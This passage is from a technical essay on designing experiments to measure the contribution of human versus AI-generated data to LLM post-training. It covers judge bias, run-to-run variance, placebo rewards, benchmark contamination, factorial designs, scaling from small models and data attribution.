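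The score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama. This does not prove that those two judges were fair, because the score measures how far two judges disagree and so cannot detect a bias they share.

Leakage can also produce false trends. Li and colleagues found that it grew with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. If researchers gradually replaced human answers with an LLM's and used the same LLM as the judge, scores could rise steadily even if quality never changed. Leakage was also highest for the smallest student models, so a comparison across model sizes could wrongly suggest that synthetic data helps small models most.

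Style seems to explain part of the bias. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified who had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect.

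Li and colleagues tested several remedies for GPT-4's bias as a judge. Using pairs that people had already judged, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured related models than unrelated ones. The gap was 17.8 points without a remedy. Telling GPT-4 in the prompt to be impartial did not help (18.3 points), but estimating the bias on similar held-out examples and correcting for it reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

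An unrelated judge is a simpler remedy, but outsiders often can't tell whether two models are related, since one may have been trained on the other's answers from the web. Researchers should therefore check the main results with several unrelated judges and with blind human raters. Tasks with checkable answers reduce the problem further, and leakage was lowest on mathematics questions.

Human raters have biases of their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. Assertiveness distorted the raters' judgement of errors, and they preferred the more assertive answers. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency in their overall preference scores.

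Human raters' preference for assertive answers can bias a comparison of human and AI labels. A model trained on human preferences may learn to sound assertive and then win votes from human raters because of that style. Blinding does not remove this bias, since the raters can still see the style. Researchers can reduce it by asking some raters to check facts instead of choosing the answer they like better.

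### Differences between runs

Training the same model on the same data twice usually gives two different scores. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples and the answers the model tries during reinforcement learning. If each arm has n runs, and scores within an arm have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two arms' average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n).

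Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real difference d. For this, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

$$d = 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

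If s is 1 point, researchers need about 16 runs per arm to detect a 1-point effect and about 4 to detect a 2-point effect. When n is small, they should add a run or two because they must also estimate s from the same runs. With two runs per arm, as in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, researchers can detect only effects of about 2.8 times s or more, even before this correction. An effect of 0.1 points, like the one the Skywork team said might be chance, would take about 1,600 runs per arm to detect if s were 1 point.

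Measurements of s vary widely in recent work. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on code with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. At those values, detecting a 1-point effect would take about 4 runs per arm for the larger models and 8 to 16 for the smaller ones.

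*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, reports three LoRA training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Scores varied more between these runs than they did in response to any change of data or recipe tested. The model's reasoning stayed in Greek in all three runs, and its length barely changed. One outcome can therefore need many more runs than another measured on the same models.

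Three runs also give only a rough estimate of s. If three scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and come from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 points. Over that range, detecting a 1-point effect would take from about 4 to more than 600 runs per arm. Researchers can improve the estimate by pooling runs from several arms, as long as scores vary by similar amounts within each arm.

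A model's score can also change when researchers test it again without retraining it, because most tests let the model choose among likely tokens at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine fixed models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on three mathematics benchmarks. The variation was especially large on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. (The upper figures may describe the full spread of scores, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points.)

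Many published gains from reinforcement learning on small models fell within this variation. Hardware also affected results, with the same model's score on AIME 2024 differing by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks and using the same hardware and software for every model.

Repeated testing is cheap compared with repeated training, and it can greatly reduce the number of training runs. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1 point between training runs and 6 points between evaluations of one trained model. The run formula then gives:

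| Evaluations of each trained model | Standard deviation of a run's average score | Runs per arm to detect a 1-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | about 590 |
| 10 | 2.1 | about 74 |
| 64 | 1.25 | about 25 |

Beyond that, more evaluations help little, since even an unlimited number would leave the 16 runs required by the variation in training.

The choice of questions adds another error. If a model answers half of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 points as an estimate of its accuracy on all questions of that kind. More training runs do not reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same 500 questions. Adding questions reduces it. Comparing the two arms question by question also helps, because a question that is hard for both then has little effect on the difference.

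Published margins of error often cover only one of these sources. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on language agents, reports confidence intervals that mainly cover variation between test scenarios. The researchers therefore also ran the 200-task test five times for each of three models and found standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. Those repeats measure how much a fixed model's answers vary. Estimating the variation between training runs would require training each model again.

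### Placebo rewards and labels

In drug trials, some patients receive a placebo because people may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Language models can also improve when the training signal contains no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with weaker or meaningless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark at the start, for 300 steps with each reward:

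| Which answers received the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Grading with correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, so someone who saw only the first row might credit the correct answers with too much. The random rewards helped some other Qwen models too, but usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The advantage of correct rewards was clearer on AIME 2025, whose questions people wrote after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

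Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 96% of its answers. Making it begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

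Random rewards could strengthen such a habit through clipping, a rule that limits how much a training step can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. The rule therefore leaves more room to reinforce what the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gain no longer appeared reliably, and the results varied greatly between seeds.

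*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes this account, arguing that Qwen models had seen the test questions in pretraining and that random rewards helped them recall the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes much of the gain to memorisation, and reports the same contamination pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

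In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping had too small an effect to provide a useful signal. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that contamination in Qwen-Math does not fully explain such gains. They propose that a strong model suffers less from random rewards because it writes fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce by chance.

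*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) tested this idea by training two versions of OLMo-2 7B on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other from slightly later, after training on a more specialised mixture had begun. When both were trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The same number of wrong answers was rewarded in both cases, so that number cannot explain the difference.

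Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems, so leaked test questions cannot fully explain their gains either. But the effect was unstable. In their main experiment, random rewards raised the later version's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended at 59% to 77.5%. Across twelve versions saved during this stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. This instability may partly explain why their results differ from those of Wu and colleagues, who used a different model.

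The baseline is in dispute too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, tested the original models incorrectly and so reported baseline scores that were too low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, concludes that the cause remains open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

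Experiments need a placebo arm however this dispute is resolved. Researchers should not credit a gain to the content of the labels until a model trained on shuffled or random labels has failed to show the same gain. For preference data, they can make a third copy of the pairs and randomly mark one answer in each as better. For rubrics, they can give each prompt a rubric written for a different prompt. The prompts, answers, number of training steps and training method must stay the same.

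A placebo also helps to interpret a tie. If models trained on human and AI labels do equally well, both kinds of label may be good, or neither may matter. A model trained on shuffled labels would do clearly worse in the first case and about as well in the second. In the label swap by Lee and colleagues, label content probably mattered for summaries, since a better labelling prompt led to a better model, but only a comparison with shuffled labels would have measured how much.

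The placebo arm needs as many runs as the others, and sometimes more. The scores that Mao and colleagues give for their eight main runs imply a standard deviation of at least about 25 points. With that much variation, the run formula gives about 100 runs per arm to detect a 10-point difference. Hardly any run will score near the average in such a case, so researchers should also publish every run's score.

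### Learning the test instead of the skill

Either source of data can contain test questions. A contractor may copy a problem from a public benchmark, and a model may reproduce one it saw in pretraining. The test score then rises more than the skill does, and the source with more leaked questions looks better.

Wu and colleagues checked for leaked questions by giving models the first 60% of each problem and having them continue the text. The table shows how often the continuation exactly matched the rest of the original problem:

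| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem. This is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model cannot normally solve a problem whose last part is missing. The check may miss problems that a model has seen worded differently.

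If the base model has memorised a test's answers, the test can mislead even when both arms start from that model, because one kind of training may make the answers easier to recall. Researchers therefore need held-out tasks that neither arm has seen at any stage. They can use questions that people wrote after the cutoff dates of the pretraining data and both post-training datasets, or generate new ones, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic. Recent competitions often have few questions, and generated problems are plentiful but usually cover a narrow skill, so using both is safer than relying on either alone.

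A model can also gain points by learning to answer in the form the test requires. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a prompt, greatly lowered the base model's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it had reached without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post connected with the work by Shao and colleagues, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

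Human and synthetic data often differ in format, so a test that favours one format can seriously bias a comparison between them. Suppose synthetic answers always end with a boxed result, human answers do not, and the test program looks for a box. A model trained on the synthetic data could score higher even if the human answers taught better mathematics. The bias can also favour the human data, as it may have done when Ashok and May tested models on the same datasets that supplied their human examples.

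The easiest way to keep differences in format from distorting the comparison is to test every model, including the untrained one, with several prompts and with a few worked examples. Researchers can also convert the human and synthetic answers to the same format before training, using a program or an LLM told to change only the layout. An LLM might still correct mistakes or add its own style, so it should process both sets.

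The third way is to add a format-matched control, an extra arm that teaches the format without the skill. Shao and colleagues came close to this when they rewarded any boxed answer. That reward raised the score by 13.8 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3 points more than that. For SFT, the control could train on the starting model's own answers to the same prompts, rewritten in the format of the test. If training on human answers beats this control on held-out questions, the human answers have taught the model something beyond the format.

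### Why one score is not enough

Even after taking these precautions, researchers should report skill, instruction following, safety and style separately. A human dataset might raise a writing score by 6 points and lower a safety score by 4, while a synthetic one raises both by 1. Both average a 1-point gain, but a company that sells a writing tool would choose the human dataset, while one that runs a medical chatbot would choose the synthetic one. Publishing all the scores lets readers weigh them by their own needs.

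An unchanged score can also hide a change in behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied which tests a program ran to compute the reward for code. In two of the 32-billion-parameter settings, the models solved 61.7% and 61.6% of problems. But how often solutions failed because they were wrong, and how often because they exceeded time or memory limits, differed between the two settings by more than the variation between seeds.

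The four outcomes also need different measurements. A program can check a mathematics answer or a word limit, but judgements of style vary by reader, so style needs to be assessed by people or by judges unrelated to the training data. If the scores were combined, any bias in judging style would affect the result for skill.

Reporting more outcomes increases the risk of false alarms. If researchers test four independent outcomes at the 5% level and no real differences exist, they have a 19% chance of getting at least one false positive. They should choose the main outcome before training starts, or use a stricter level for each outcome. With four outcomes, a common correction lowers the level to 1.25%, which raises the number of runs per arm needed to detect the same effect by about 40%.

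## Designing the experiments for a frontier-scale model

Testing several components separately, on several outcomes and with enough repeats, can take hundreds of training runs. Few developers would do that many with a model of hundreds of billions of parameters. They need far fewer large runs if they vary several components at once, do most of the work on smaller models, and save the full-size runs for questions that the smaller runs don't resolve.

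### Four components in two versions

A programme for a large model could cover four components, each with a human and an automated version:

| | Component | Human version | Automated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | SFT answers | Experts write the answers | A model answers the same prompts |
| B | Preference labels | People choose the better of two answers | An LLM judge chooses, on the same pairs |
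| C | Gold set for filtering | People label the small set that guides the filter | LLMs label the same set |
| D | Reinforcement learning tasks | Experts write tasks and rubrics | A model writes both, on the same subjects |

Each component is compared with an automated version, so its contribution is the gain from using people instead of a model for that job. The developer should list the models used in the automated versions and set a cutoff date for the earlier human work that both versions may build on.

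The components also have to be separable. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment with four components, two of which used the same checking program, so the measured effect of one partly included the effect of the other. Preference labels and the gold set could overlap in the same way. To prevent this, the filter should only keep or remove examples, never change their labels.

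A simple budget rule is to give both versions the same number of examples and training steps, and to record what each cost. *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (2026) describes a similar rule for a chemistry model, in which the researchers replaced their synthetic fine-tuning data with an equal volume of conventional chemistry questions. The developer can also compare human and automated work at equal cost by adding a small-model arm and using the money saved by automation to buy more automated data.

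Before training starts, the developer should also name one main outcome, such as the score on new tasks from experts who supplied no training data. Instruction following, safety and style can be secondary outcomes, each with its own score. Every arm should run the stages in the same order, because the order of data sources can change final performance, as *Commutator Memory* (2026) notes.

Training settings should be tuned separately for each arm of the experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model of 125 million parameters on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version did better at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, but the stricter version did better when the rate was slightly higher. Using the same fixed setting for both datasets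 can therefore determine which one performs better, whereas a developer would normally tune the settings to whichever dataset it used.

The developer should try the same number of settings for each arm and pick the best one using tasks that are not part of the final test. It should then train again with new seeds, since the best trial run probably also benefited from luck. For small models, Wang and colleagues propose saving compute by training on every dataset with a very small learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation with a tuned 1-billion-parameter model to over 0.95. They tested it only in pretraining, so a developer would have to check that it also works for post-training.

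### Varying the components together

A design that automates one of the four components at a time has five arms, including an all-human baseline, but it cannot detect interactions between components. A factorial design can, because it varies the components in combination. With four components, each either human or automated, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

A well-chosen half of these combinations is enough for many purposes. To construct it, write +1 for human and −1 for automated, choose A, B and C freely, and set D = ABC, the product of the other three:

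| Arm | A: SFT answers | B: preference labels | C: gold set | D: tasks and rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | automated | automated | automated | automated |
| 2 | human | automated | automated | human |
| 3 | automated | human | automated | human |
| 4 | human | human | automated | automated |
| 5 | automated | automated | human | human |
| 6 | human | automated | human | automated |
| 7 | automated | human | human | automated |
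| 8 | human | human | human | human |

The main effect of a component is the average score of the four arms with its human version, minus the average of the other four. For SFT answers, it is the average of arms 2, 4, 6 and 8 minus the average of arms 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of the other components is human in two arms of each group, so their main effects cancel out.

With three seeds per arm, there are 24 runs, and each main effect compares 12 runs with 12 others. If scores in an arm have a standard deviation s of 1 point, the standard error is

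$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{12}} \approx 0.41$$

The smallest effect that the experiment can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times as large, or about 1.1 points. If the five arms of the obvious design share the same 24 runs, each gets 4.8 on average, and the standard error of a comparison between two arms is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{4.8}} \approx 0.65$$

The smallest detectable effect is then about 1.8 points. Getting down to 1.1 would take 12 runs per arm, or 60 in total. (The stricter significance level for four tests would raise the figures for both designs by about a fifth.)

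The factorial design is more precise because every run contributes to all four comparisons. Medical researchers use it for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that tested seven treatment components and needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one of them. Seven separate trials with the same power would need about 4,400.

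Testing all 16 combinations would estimate the main effects as precisely as the half fraction does with the same total number of runs. The half fraction is cheaper because the developer has only eight arms to tune and, if training takes several rounds, only eight sets of model answers to label.

The design loses the ability to tell certain interactions apart. In arms 1, 4, 5 and 8, the SFT answers and preference labels come from the same kind of source as each other, and so do the gold set and the tasks. In the other four arms, both pairs are mixed. If the first group does unusually well, either pair could be the reason. AB is therefore confounded with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Relabelling the components does not help, because each pair's interaction is always confounded with that of the remaining pair.

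This matters in post-training, where interactions are common. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review for biomaterials researchers, advises using such fractions only when interactions are negligible compared with the main effects. That is stricter than necessary here, because setting D = ABC mixes the main effects only with three-way interactions, such as A with BCD, and not with two-way interactions. Maghsoodloo, in university course notes, likewise recommends sacrificing the highest-order interaction. The developer still has to assume that three-way interactions are small.

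Interactions are also harder to measure. As defined earlier, an interaction combines four averages. Each average in this design comes from six runs, so the standard error is s√(4/6), or 0.82 points, and the smallest detectable interaction is about 2.3 points. If one of the confused pairs shows a large effect, the developer can run the other eight arms to find out which interaction caused it.

The experiment on scientific simulators used this fraction, with eight arms instead of 16. Its main effects pointed to a best combination that was not among the eight, so the researchers ran that one as well. A developer should also run the combination that the main effects favor if it was not among the original arms. The table above, for example, does not include the recipe with automated SFT answers and human versions of everything else.

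A main effect is an average over different versions of the other components. (With only two components, it equals the Shapley value.) Because of this averaging, it does not show exactly what would happen if the developer automated one component and left the others human. To find that out, the developer can compare the relevant arms directly, with less precision, or repeat those arms more often.

### Components that enter in several rounds

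Developers often repeat their post-training stages, so "removing" a component can mean removing it from the last round or from every round. Suppose a five-round recipe scores 70 with human preference labels, 69 with AI labels in the last round only, and 64 with AI labels in all five rounds. The human labels contribute 1 point in the first comparison and 6 in the second. Similarly, in the Skywork experiment described earlier, the benefit of human guidance was nearly twice as large after eight rounds as after one.

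Earlier human labels can influence the last round through both the training data and the model's weights. *TELLER* (2026), for example, describes a model for linking table entries to a knowledge base. The second round of training started from the first-round model and used that model's remaining errors as training data. Replacing the labels in the second round would leave the first round's influence in both the data and the weights. Restarting from the base model would remove that influence from the weights, but not from the data that earlier models had helped to make.

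There are two main ways to run the experiment. The developer can take one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and branch from it into different arms, or it can rerun every round in every arm. The costs for eight arms and five rounds are:

| Design | Question | Rounds of training per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Branch before round 5 | What would one round without the component cost? | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Branch before round 3 | What would three rounds without it cost? | 2 + 8 × 3 = 26 |
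| Rerun everything | What would the recipe have achieved without it? | 8 × 5 = 40 |

Branching suits a company deciding whether to keep its annotators for the next model, since the company already has the results of their earlier work. Rerunning is better for judging how much the whole recipe depended on people.

Human labelling widens the cost gap between full reruns and branching before the last round. In a full rerun, each arm's model generates different answers, so labels for one arm can't be reused for another. Four of the eight arms use human preference labels. At 10,000 pairs per round, these four would need a total of 200,000 labels per seed, which would cost $200,000 to $2 million at the prices Lambert gives. If the arms branch before the last round and the shared checkpoint generates the answers, all four can use the same 10,000 labels.

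An old reward model probably could not supply the labels for later rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that its developers improved in production over many rounds. Reward models trained on earlier batches of preferences predicted later batches with only 55% to 60% accuracy for one kind of data and 50% to 55% for another. Guessing would give 50%.

If all 24 runs branch from the same checkpoint, the experiment also can't measure variation between training histories, so the result may hold only for that checkpoint. A better plan is to train three histories with different seeds and branch each into eight arms. That takes 36 rounds instead of the 120 needed to rerun everything three times, and comparing arms within each history cancels out much of the difference between histories.

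A sensible compromise is to use both designs on small models and only branching on the large one. If removing a contribution from every round has three times the effect of removing it from only the last round at two small sizes, the developer can estimate the long-run effect at full size by tripling the last-round effect measured there, on the stated assumption that the ratio stays the same.

### Whether small experiments carry over

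The largest test of small-scale predictions concerns pretraining data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, and used the small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the computing, were correct for roughly 80% of pairs.

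Ranking datasets with small models is far better than guessing, but it leaves about 60 of the 300 possible pairs in the wrong order. The small models' reliability also varied greatly by test. They could predict results on some science questions with very little compute, while results on other tests, such as those on social situations, were hard to predict at any size. Extrapolating a trend from several sizes was no more efficient than ranking the datasets at one size. If a small experiment gets the direction of each effect right 80% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets the direction right for all four components only 41% of the time. Accuracy should be higher for large effects, since errors are most likely when two datasets perform similarly.

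Post-training data shows a similar pattern on a smaller sample. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven SFT recipes on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Recipes that did well on the smaller model tended to do well on the larger one, though the third-best dropped to fifth. The gaps between recipes changed more than their ranking, with one recipe trailing the leader by 6 points on the smaller model and by 0.2 on the larger. A developer can therefore hope to learn from a small model which human inputs matter, but not how much they will raise a larger model's score.

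Rerunning an experiment on a small model doesn't show whether the result will hold for a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating the same data 36 times was better than 24 times for a model of 35 million parameters, but worse for one of 80 million. A more precise measurement on the smaller model would only have confirmed the wrong choice for the larger one. Testing a second size is more useful because it shows whether the effect changes with model size.

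*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that the ranking of two post-training methods reversed as model size increased. On school mathematics problems, SFT beat a preference-training method called SimPO by almost 16 points at 1.5 billion parameters and lost to it by 9 at 7 billion. Much of the second gap came from answer format. When Li's test program searched more flexibly for the final answer, SFT gained 3.9 points and SimPO lost 4.9, which left them nearly equal. The effect of the training method evidently changed with size, but SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters depended on the scoring rule. Li also used LoRA for all runs at 7 billion parameters, but full training for the main comparison at smaller sizes. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li did not compare it with full training at 7 billion, where the choice could matter.

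The closest precedent at large scale is the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. *Tülu 3* (2024) published the recipe, data and code for smaller models, and *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes what changed when the Allen Institute for AI applied them to the largest one. RLVR improved scores on difficult mathematics more at 405 billion parameters than at 70 or 8 billion. The largest model also did better when trained on difficult mathematics problems alone, whereas the smaller ones benefited from a varied mixture. An ablation at 8 billion parameters would therefore have understated what RLVR contributes at 405 billion and favoured a different set of tasks.

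This evidence comes from one large model, not a controlled comparison. Ai2 could do little tuning at that size and ran out of compute before the mathematics score levelled off, so some of the difference between model sizes may come from training settings or from when training stopped.

### Learning speed and final ceiling

When training stops matters especially in reinforcement learning, since one arm may learn quickly and another may end up higher. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two by fitting a curve to each run:

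$$R(c) = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (c_{mid}/c)^k}$$

Here c is the compute used so far, R₀ is the score at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that the run approaches. c_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and k sets how steeply the score climbs. For example, two hypothetical arms both start at 30%, with k = 2. The automated tasks have a ceiling of 60% and reach their halfway point after 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The human tasks have a ceiling of 65% and reach their halfway point after 4,000 GPU-hours.

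| GPU-hours | Automated tasks | Human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| 8,000 | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| 16,000 | 59.5% | 62.9% |

Someone who stopped after 2,000 GPU-hours would conclude that the human tasks were 8 points worse. Khatri and colleagues observed such crossings with real training choices. For instance, small batches did better early on, but larger ones later overtook them.

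They also ran leave-one-out tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, changing one part of their recipe back to a standard version and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached a similar ceiling but learned more slowly. One part, a more precise number format in the model's last layer, had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% when they added it to a basic recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference on the same model but did matter on a larger one. A leave-one-out test alone would have missed this interaction, which is another reason to use the factorial design.

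None of these tests compared human with automated input, but the method would work for that too. A developer could fit a curve to each arm and report speed and ceiling separately. They would need to repeat runs, because ceilings from three identical runs varied by about 2 points either way.

The curves also have limits. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted scores at twice the computing used for the fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found predictions reliable up to about twice the computing in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. It adds that the ceiling usually becomes visible only in runs longer than most researchers can afford. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the data were sufficient to estimate the ceiling only for the smallest model, with 20 million parameters. If training stops well before the curve flattens,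 a developer should report scores at several fixed amounts of computing and make no claim about the ceiling.

### From small models to four full-size runs

The evidence on scale suggests running the factorial design at two or three smaller sizes, then testing the most important pair of components at full size. Experiments can cover a wide range of sizes within one model family. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues) studied reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

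Suppose the full-size model has 400 billion parameters, and the cost of a run is proportional to the number of parameters. Counting one full-size post-training run as 1, a single-round programme might cost:

| Step | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion: five trial settings in each of eight arms | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 4 billion: eight arms, three seeds | 24 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 12 billion: three trial settings in each arm | 24 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
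| 12 billion: eight arms, three seeds | 24 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 40 billion: eight arms, one seed | 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 400 billion: three new arms | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 123 | | 5.88 |

The developer would also run the placebo arms and, if necessary, the other eight combinations at the smallest size. For the two largest sizes, it would choose each arm's settings by extrapolating the trend in that arm's best settings from the smaller models, rather than tuning each arm again.

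The full-size stage tests two components in all four combinations, with the other two fixed as in the released recipe. The developer should pick the component with the largest effect and the one that seems to interact with it most. If those are the preference labels and the gold set, the four scores directly measure their interaction, which the half fraction could not separate from the AD interaction. The released model can serve as one of the four, so the developer needs only three new runs. But the released model must not have an unfair advantage. For example, if the developer chose it from 20 checkpoints, the developer must also choose from 20 in each of the other arms.

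With one run in each of four arms, the standard error is s for a main effect and 2s for the interaction, where s is the standard deviation between repeated runs. If s is 0.5 points, about the highest value found for 32-billion-parameter models in the coding study described earlier, the smallest detectable main effect is 1.4 points and the smallest detectable interaction is 2.8 points. Full-size runs can therefore confirm only large contributions. Four single runs cannot provide an estimate of s, so it would have to come from smaller models.

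Full-size experiments are more convincing if the developer first writes down a prediction based on the smaller models, such as that human labels will add 2 to 4 points. A result of 3 would support using small models for this component in future, and a result of −1 would be a strong warning against it. Even a comparison between two small sizes is imprecise. The difference between two main effects, each with a standard error of 0.41, has a standard error of 0.58, so only a change of about 1.6 points or more is likely to be detected.

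### Data attribution as a substitute

Data attribution estimates which training examples influenced a model, usually without training it again. Its best-known tools are influence functions. They estimate how the error on a test example z′ would change if one training example z were left out:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Each ∇L is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would most alter the error on that example. The matrix H describes how the training error curves near the finished model's parameters. An example scores high if learning from it moved the parameters in a direction that also reduces the error on the test example.

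Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* why this can fail for language models. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does. Even the exact effect of leaving out one example varies by chance between retraining runs, and it can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If 1,000 expert answers all teach the same fact, leaving out any one changes almost nothing, so the individual influences would add up to a contribution near zero, even though leaving out all 1,000 would remove the fact.

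To test the method, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the examples that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence functions identified those examples. The examples identified were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. The models were about the size of GPT-2, far smaller than a current assistant.

The answer also depends on what the method estimates. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simple image classifier for which influence could be calculated exactly. Measuring the effect of removing each example ranked the examples differently from measuring the effect of giving each one more weight. Changing the measure of behaviour, for example from the error to the margin between two answers, also changed the ranking. The approximations became less accurate as the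 change to the training data grew. Replacing every human label in a dataset is a very large change, so these estimates should be least reliable for that kind of question.

Tests of data attribution on language models have produced mixed results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a simple keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. It also compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential SFT examples. The rewriting results are the most useful to a developer, who would replace human answers with synthetic ones rather than delete them.

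Attribution is still useful for deciding what to test. It might flag 2,000 of 50,000 expert answers that seem to matter most for legal questions. The developer could then do two small training runs, replacing those 2,000 answers in one and a random 2,000 in the other. If only the first replacement lowers performance on legal questions, attribution has identified answers that matter, but the evidence for their contribution comes from the retraining.

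### What to publish

A reader needs the following to interpret a claimed contribution:

1. The component, its comparator and the budget rule, with the human work that both versions inherited.
2. The planned main outcome, and the date on which the developer fixed the plan.
3. The size of each model tested, and whether the full-size model was among them.
4. The score of every arm and every run, with the number of seeds and evaluations.
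5. How many training settings the developer tried in each arm.
6. For repeated rounds, which rounds changed and where each model's data and starting weights came from.
7. Who or what judged the answers, and how the judge is related to the models that wrote the training data.
8. Any runs that the developer left out, with the reason.

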